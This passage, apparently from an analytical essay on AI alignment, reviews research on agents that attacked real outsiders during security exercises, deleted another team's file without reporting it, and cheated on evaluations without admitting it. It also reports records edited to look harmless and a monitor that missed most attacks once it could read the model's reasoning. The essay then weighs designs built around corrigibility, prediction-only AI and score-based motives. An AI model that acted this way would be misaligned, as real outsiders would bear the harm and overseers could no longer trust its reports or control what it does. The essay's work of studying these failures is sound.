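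Opus 4.7 presents a different problem, because it knew that the company was real. Asked at various points in the attack, it said so 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. Anthropic edited its evidence as well:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
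|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 behaved very differently once it learned that it lacked permission. Learning more about the company had no effect, as one would expect, since the model already believed the company was real. This makes Opus 4.7 easier to control than Mythos 5, but its good conduct depended on someone else forbidding the attack. It raised the question of permission itself in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission to attack a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had.

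A checker like Opus 4.7 would leave a drug cabinet alone if it saw a notice on the door, but a committed checker would also wonder about cabinets without one.

### "This would harm a real person"

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether knowing about the harm was enough to stop a model. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the maintainer. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise and that tampering with the project would affect real people. A simulator supplied all the results, so nobody was in danger.

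They then let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it about the situation. They ran 225 continuations per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Preparing a further attack counted as continuing, so not every run caused damage.

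Six of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same gap. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But the result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

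A model deep in a task may also not have the relevant judgment in mind, even though it would give that judgment if asked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the transcripts with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In short tests, the effects of training that explains reasons had carried over from giving advice to resisting temptation, but here the models' good answers did little to restrain them in long, difficult tests.

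When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it argued badly. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial too, though many human programmers use such assistants. It made more of these arguments than weaker models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

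In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued roughly that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack an uninvolved stranger, so this person couldn't be one. The first half of that argument is sound moral reasoning and would earn credit on a test of moral recognition, but Mythos 5 used it as a reason to go ahead.

### Error, indifference or weak concern

The simplest explanation, that the models were sincerely mistaken, fits the evidence poorly. They did have grounds for the mistake, since the instructions in Anthropic's exercises described a closed simulation and much of their training takes place in imitations of real websites and programs. During training, Mythos 5 had occasionally excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true there. But a sincerely mistaken model should become less confident as the evidence against its belief grows. Järviniemi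 and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and it became more confident that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Another model, asked to judge what Mythos 5 had learned in the meantime, found that the new evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in only 1. Opus 4.7's case fits the explanation only as a mistake about permission.

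Mythos 5 might instead resemble the amoralist, who knows about the harm and doesn't care. Its indifference to signs that the target was real suggests this, as do some of its replies. Anthropic found that it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. When researchers pressed it on why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 points where the model was writing about a simulation. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can invent things.

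An amoralist, though, would not need to persuade itself of anything. In Anthropic's later simulations, whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm, its stated reasoning was either that the whole setting was simulated or that the computers were real but the people were bots. It also gave up its original plan when a line of output stated a fact it could not dispute, even though the line did not prohibit anything.

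Excuses could still be useful to an agent that didn't care, because other people read them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it, because reading the reasoning had allayed its suspicions. But nobody has shown that the model produced the excuses for this purpose, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest.

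A weak concern about harm, which the task usually overrides, fits more of the evidence. It would explain why Mythos 5 bothered to argue that nobody was real, why all its errors pointed in one direction, and why a recent reminder stopped it while an older one often didn't. The research model showed a similar concern, which depended on the facts but was seldom strong enough to stop it. It had stopped when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, and never when researchers gave the company an invented name.

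The research model was much more cautious after Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end a task it believed to be impossible, with no penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that began when its target shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. A model somewhat reluctant to attack outsiders would do this, but so would a score-modeller with nothing left to gain. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to attach a penalty to the same exit and see how large a penalty the model would accept to avoid harming someone.

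### Keeping to the task

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept working on the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued other goals, cooperated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and was preparing another piece of malicious software, for the same purpose as the first, when its time ran out.

In AISI's incident, when someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. But AISI also concludes that the agents did these things to complete the challenge.

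Mythos 5 showed a kind of coherence. It kept pursuing a single goal through many hours and repeated failures, and it changed its beliefs rather than give up that goal. An agent that lost interest would have been much less dangerous. But Mythos 5 lacked stability across situations. The exercises were meant to measure a model's skill on targets the testers had supplied, and once the intended route was blocked, finding the hidden information no longer served that purpose.

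### Newer models

Both organisations built simulated versions of these incidents to test other models. In its main simulation, Anthropic gave models an exercise with no permitted solution and counted how often they did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second test, models could complete their work only by probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 varied security scenarios, ran each two to five times per model, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

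| | Severe harm (150 runs) | Tried to leave the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% of 500 runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% of 200 runs |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% of 500 runs |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% of 300 runs |

The rates in the first column are high partly because that column counts more kinds of act than the last, and partly because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Still, Mythos 5 did worst in every column, so its conduct was not just the result of one badly configured exercise.

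It is less clear that the newer models care more. In only 2% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. They may behave better because they recognise the test, and AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real system.

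A low attack rate can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5's mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task. Anyone who counted only attacks in these tests would find the two models almost equally safe, but GPT-5.5 would be more worrying if the obstacles disappeared.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they have only indirect evidence. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of episodes for five models. If training were rewarding the habit, the rate should have risen as training went on, but it didn't.

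Anthropic did find a way to reduce this biased reasoning. Some training tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them, and released the second because employees found it more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. Anthropic later ran additional training from the same midway point, with more of these and other alignment tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This makes the bias seem less like a fixed part of the model's character, but it doesn't show that the tasks taught the model to care about outsiders. They may have taught it that failure is sometimes acceptable.

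### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Few models will ever attack a stranger's computer, but many get the chance to take a forbidden shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of capability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in that study cheated on security tasks and most wouldn't admit it when asked. CyberScoop reports that fewer than half of the models' responses called the cheating wrong when a user challenged them, and that more capable models were no more prone to cheat. The gap between words and conduct can therefore also run the other way, with a model failing to condemn an act even after it has been caught doing it.

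In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan released a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The figures below for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same results.

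| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models differ from one another more than Neon differs from the best model in the table, so a customer can't judge a model by who made it. The best models' low rates also show that training on scores doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating.

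*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about more important work. An experiment at Anthropic gives this some support. Researchers simulated a real attack from July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tried carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The absence of reward hacking is less informative, since Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that did not attack.

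## Proposals to build AI with or without values of its own

AI developers disagree about whether a system should have a stake in its work. Some want an AI that defers to people and has no moral values of its own. Others want one that would care about a patient even if nobody had told it to. Their design documents are evidence of what they expect to stay stable in new situations, and why, but not that a system built to the design would turn out that way. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack a real company, even though its developer wants its models to have good values.

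### Correctability as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes giving an AI the single goal of keeping certain people able to oversee and correct it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it supports such correction instead of resisting it. Harms (2024) argues in *0. CAST* that corrigibility should be the only target of training, rather than one good property among many. Potham and Harms (2025) describe the goal in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* as "empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control" the AI.

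A checker built this way would report a patient's failing kidneys because the pharmacists need to know about such dangers to direct its work. The patient herself wouldn't matter to it. If the pharmacists told it to stop checking kidneys, it would explain what they would lose and then stop.

The proposal's main attractions are that designers wouldn't have to specify everything people value, which leaves fewer values to get wrong, and that the AI would have no moral motive for resisting correction. A checker that wanted to protect patients would have a reason to resist a shutdown if it believed more of them would die without it. Almost any other goal creates the same problem, because an AI can't pursue it once switched off. Harms's AI would protect itself only as far as its overseers needed it to.

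Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find its remaining faults, so that small errors in training would shrink over time. He has since published a list of flaws in his proposal, including a mathematical definition that could favour ruining the universe. Another flaw is brittleness, because an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what gives people power might defend that idea instead of helping to correct it.

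Harms considers manipulation the hardest problem. Whenever an AI explains something to its overseers, it may change what they want, and nobody has a precise test for when explanation becomes manipulation. A perfectly corrigible AI would also serve bad overseers just as well as good ones, so if the hospital's managers wanted to conceal deaths, the checker would have no objection of its own.

A summary of an October 2025 podcast interview with Harms reports "no benchmarks, no training runs, no papers testing the idea in practice". Harms's proposal needs an AI that would raise the question of permission on its own. Opus 4.7's behavior is indirect evidence on this point, since it obeyed an explicit ban but seldom raised the question itself.

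### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an AI that pursues no goals in the world, not even the goal of being correctable. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

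Suppose a pharmacist asks how likely a patient is to bleed on the usual dose. Based on the records, there is a 30% chance that the patient's kidneys are failing, which would make the risk 42%. Otherwise the risk is 2%. The system would answer 14%, because 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.14. It wouldn't send a warning or care whether anyone confirmed one. Bengio has compared such a system to a psychologist, who can understand and predict bad behaviour without taking part in it.

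The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose is the indifferent expert without the other motives that made the expert hard to predict. They expect it to stay safe because each question has one ideal answer, the probability that the evidence supports, so a hidden goal could not influence the answer. But a real system would only approximate that ideal, and it would learn from text in which people constantly pursue goals. It would become an agent if it started to choose its answers for their effect on events.

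Someone could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by writing a short program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. This would be profitable. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because acting lets a system choose what to investigate and so learn faster.

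Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. This design moves moral judgment out of the machine, but people would still have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept. They would also have to set the threshold carefully, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions a night, each with a probability of harm just under a 0.1% limit, would cause about ten harms a night without breaking the rule. Bengio and colleagues' paper sets out a research plan and does not report tests of a finished system.

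### Microsoft's code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

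The rule about violations addresses conduct like that of Mythos 5, which kept attacking outsiders to complete an exercise. Under Microsoft's code, a checker that could finish its night's work only by exploiting a software fault would have to leave the work unfinished. What it did when nobody was looking would depend on whether it had learned to follow the code or only to avoid losing points.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants to keep models from acquiring interests of their own to defend. Microsoft's draft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might have rights. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) criticises Anthropic for training Claude on a document that treats its moral status as uncertain. He argues that Claude's expressions of this uncertainty are a product of its training, not evidence about its inner life. He also thinks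 controlling a model that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

Suleyman's point about circular evidence is sound. His argument about control relies on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were trying to maximise their score on a benchmark. He describes how they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and falsified their records. One agent was to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". He asks readers to imagine how much worse this would have been if the agents had also thought of themselves as unjustly imprisoned. That belief might well have made them more dangerous, but they did all this for a score, and their apparent willingness to sacrifice themselves didn't make the attack any safer for Hugging Face.

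Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer the legal part of Suleyman's worry. They argue that US law could allow people to switch off even an AI with a person's rights, as long as its state was saved so that it could be restarted. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument concerns what people would be legally entitled to do, and an AI might still resist being switched off.

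Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the revised code to guide development from 2027. No model has been trained on it yet, so it is not known whether one would follow the code's ranking of priorities throughout a long and difficult task.

### Agents that avoid learning their goal

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a stranger way to do without built-in values. His "oblivious agents" try to score well on a measure that they also try not to understand. In simplified form, such an agent maximises

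u′ − k,

where u′ is its score on the hidden measure and k is a penalty that grows with what it knows about that measure. It can ask for the score of a situation it is considering, but it can't inspect the formula. It forgets the score once it has chosen an action. It can't erase anything else from its memory, so whatever it learns about the measure will count against it permanently.

When people tell the agent that it has done something wrong, they reveal something about the hidden measure, so the agent wants to avoid correction. Garcia argues that its best strategy is to work out what its designers would approve of and do that. He claims this holds for any hidden measure, "even if such function is completely unrelated to designers' intentions".

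Suppose the hidden measure counts confirmations. A checker expects 10 points from honest work and 40 from exploiting the fault on the night shift, and it would lose 100 points if corrected. If it is sure that the pharmacists will notice, it expects 40 − 100 = −60 points from exploiting the fault, so it works honestly. If it estimates only a 20% chance that they will notice, it expects 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, which is more than 10, so it exploits the fault. Garcia replies that designers can always set a penalty high enough to deter an agent that isn't certain of deceiving them. With a penalty of 1,000 points, exploiting the fault beats honest work only if the chance of detection is below 3%. But the designers must choose the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at hiding things.

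The oblivious agent knows what its designers want but acts on that knowledge only to avoid correction, much as a child promised sweets for playing chess might play only to get the sweets.

Garcia expects his agents to become better aligned as they grow more intelligent, because they will model their designers more accurately. They would presumably get better at deceiving their designers too. He acknowledges that an agent might find it easier to change what people want than to do what they want. His paper reports no experiments, and he says it isn't clear whether the design could work in a language model.

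### What is left if conformity fails

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic argues against building an AI that has no values of its own and only conforms to outside directives. Such an AI would refuse to help build a biological weapon only because its developer or a document prohibited it, without caring about the harm the weapon would do. Anthropic grants that this AI would be less likely to undermine human oversight to act on its own values, but objects that if it ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethical grounding.

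Someone might persuade the hospital's checker that its instructions are forged, or two managers might give it opposite orders. A checker that cares about patients would still have a reason to send warnings, while one that cares only about following instructions would have nothing else to guide it.

Harms could reply that values make an AI more likely to reject its instructions. Both claims may be true, in which case the safer design depends on how large each effect is. For example, an AI without values might reject human control in 10 of every 10,000 difficult situations and do serious harm in 5 of those. An AI with good values might reject control in 30 and do serious harm in a tenth of them, or 3, which would make it safer. But if it rejected control in 100 situations, the same rate would mean serious harm in 10, making it more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good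 estimates of the real ones.

Anthropic also worries that training an AI to be obedient and indifferent could affect its character in unintended ways. It gives the milder example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which, as The Decoder recounts, Anthropic thinks could teach Claude to care more about following procedure than about helping people. Research on emergent misalignment makes such side effects plausible, but the models in those experiments had learned to write bad code, cheat or misbehave in other ways. Deferring to people isn't obviously bad, so training an assistant to do it may not have the same effect.

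The constitution's alternative is "cultivating good judgment and sound values", which Lawfare interprets as virtue ethics, the tradition that judges conduct by a person's character. Anthropic wants Claude to be like a person who has "good personal values while also being extremely good at their job". It hopes Claude will come to endorse these values on reflection, much as Korsgaard thought agents must endorse their own principles.

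### Why safety still comes before ethics

For now, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety before ethics when the two conflict. Safety means not undermining legitimate efforts to oversee, correct or shut down the model. Claude can object to an instruction or refuse to take part in what it finds abhorrent, but it may not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's reason from the constitution: "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail."

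Each priority is meant to insure against the failure of the other. If Claude's values turn out badly, people can still correct it, and if it rejects their oversight, they can hope it will treat them decently. Suppose training fails to instil respect for oversight in one model in ten and decency in one in five. If the failures are unrelated, both occur in only one model in fifty. But if one flaw in training tends to cause both, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Reward hacking may be such a flaw, since in Anthropic's experiments it led to both deception and interference with monitors.

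The arrangement is demanding for the model, because a committed checker that foresaw deaths from its own shutdown would still have to accept the shutdown. Harms wants to avoid this conflict by leaving other values out. Anthropic instead asks Claude to value safety for its own sake as well as for the reasons given, so that a clever argument against those reasons won't be enough to undo Claude's commitment to safety. The company concedes, in a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, that some of its thinking may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect".

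Anthropic has tested how well its models match the constitution. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of online notes on one of the company's safety reports, describes scores from −3 to +3 on 15 aspects of adherence. Claude Mythos Preview scored +1.46 for ethics and led the four models compared. The notes also call Claude's own opinion of the constitution circular evidence, for the reason Suleyman gives.

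The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are better evidence, since training on the constitution reduced blackmail in situations quite unlike the training documents. But Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 still attacked outsiders during long security exercises, against both priorities. The attacks show that Anthropic didn't reliably get the character it had described, though a model trained only to conform might not have done better. To compare the designs, researchers could train one copy of a model to conform and another on the constitution, give both equally good arguments for ignoring their overseers, and see what each does if persuaded.

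### How human-like a safe motive must be

Another reason Anthropic gives Claude values is that an AI without any would be less like a human being. People have long experience of human minds and almost none of alien ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's constitution, examines how much this matters in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025).

Carlsmith was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives an AI strange drives which match human wishes only under conditions like those of its training. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would want a world with no place for people. Carlsmith accepts that an AI's motives may be alien, but argues that it can be safe without values good enough for running the world, as long as it follows instructions and doesn't try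 to seize power in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image-recognition system may label a specially doctored picture of a bus as a cat and still sort holiday photographs well.

Carlsmith's standard is much easier to meet than a perfect copy of human values, and it would allow both Harms's design and Anthropic's. But an AI would also have to meet it in situations where it could seize power. Developers can't safely create these for a test, so they have to predict the AI's conduct from situations where it couldn't succeed, and a capable AI may notice the difference. It may also create unfamiliar situations itself by looking for options no one has considered. An alien motive is probably less dangerous in an AI that refuses whole kinds of action, such as deceiving its overseers, than in one that searches for the best possible outcome by a slightly wrong measure.

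A motive isn't safe just because it is human-like. People resent being controlled, and some want power. The excuses Mythos 5 gave for continuing its attack resemble those people give when defending a bad project. People may at least find human-like failings easier to recognise, which is a modest advantage over failings nobody can anticipate.

### A harmless wish to score well

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a middle course between giving an AI good values and giving it none. Flawed rewards might give a model some unwanted motive despite its developers' efforts, in which case the developers could try to choose which one. Redwood suggests "a drive to score well at the current task", which it calls a "spillway" motivation after the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam.

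Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model that it might come to want high scores, much as people get hungry, and that acting on this wish is acceptable in training. If the model later earned reward by exploiting a flaw, training should then strengthen that wish rather than a desire for power or general malice. Inoculation prompting has a similar aim, but it relies on the model attending to a prompt each time. Once the model was in use, developers would promise it the highest score whatever it did, which would fully satisfy the wish.

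A small calculation shows how this could help. Suppose a checker gives a weight of 0.95 to its score and 0.05 to serving its patients. Exploiting the fault earns full marks but does nothing for patients, so it is worth 0.95. Honest work earns a quarter of the marks and fully serves patients, so it is worth 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05, or about 0.29. The checker therefore exploits the fault. If it gets full marks either way, honest work is worth 1 and exploiting the fault is still worth 0.95, so even a slight concern for patients is enough to make it choose honest work.

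The checker must believe the promise. With these weights, it would go back to exploiting the fault if it thought there was more than about a 7% chance that its score still depended on its actions. Developers often put false information in training tasks and tests, so a model has good reason to doubt what it is told. Redwood therefore suggests reserving part of the prompt for statements that are always true. It also considers promising a full score only for harmless behavior, but this might teach the model to make its behavior look harmless.

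The promise also doesn't make the checker care about patients. If the wish to score well had replaced every other motive during training, the checker would have no reason to work once that wish was satisfied, like the score-modeller on a fixed wage. Redwood Research regards this as an important uncertainty. Even if better motives survived, the model might have learned to think hard only to get a score, and would then be less useful once it stopped wanting one. Talking so much about scores might also make a model exploit flaws earlier and more often in training.

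The proposal would fail in a different way if the model hacked out of habit. A model that ends a program early whenever it sees a difficult test, without considering its score, won't stop because someone promises it full marks. Redwood thinks such habits would be easier to notice and train away than a general motive. It is running experiments but has not yet reported results.

The closest evidence comes from the unreleased Anthropic model that gave up, instead of attacking outsiders, once researchers let it end an impossible task without penalty. Removing the penalty for failure can evidently stop some misconduct. But the model only had to give up in this test, whereas a checker guaranteed full marks would have to keep looking for patients in danger.
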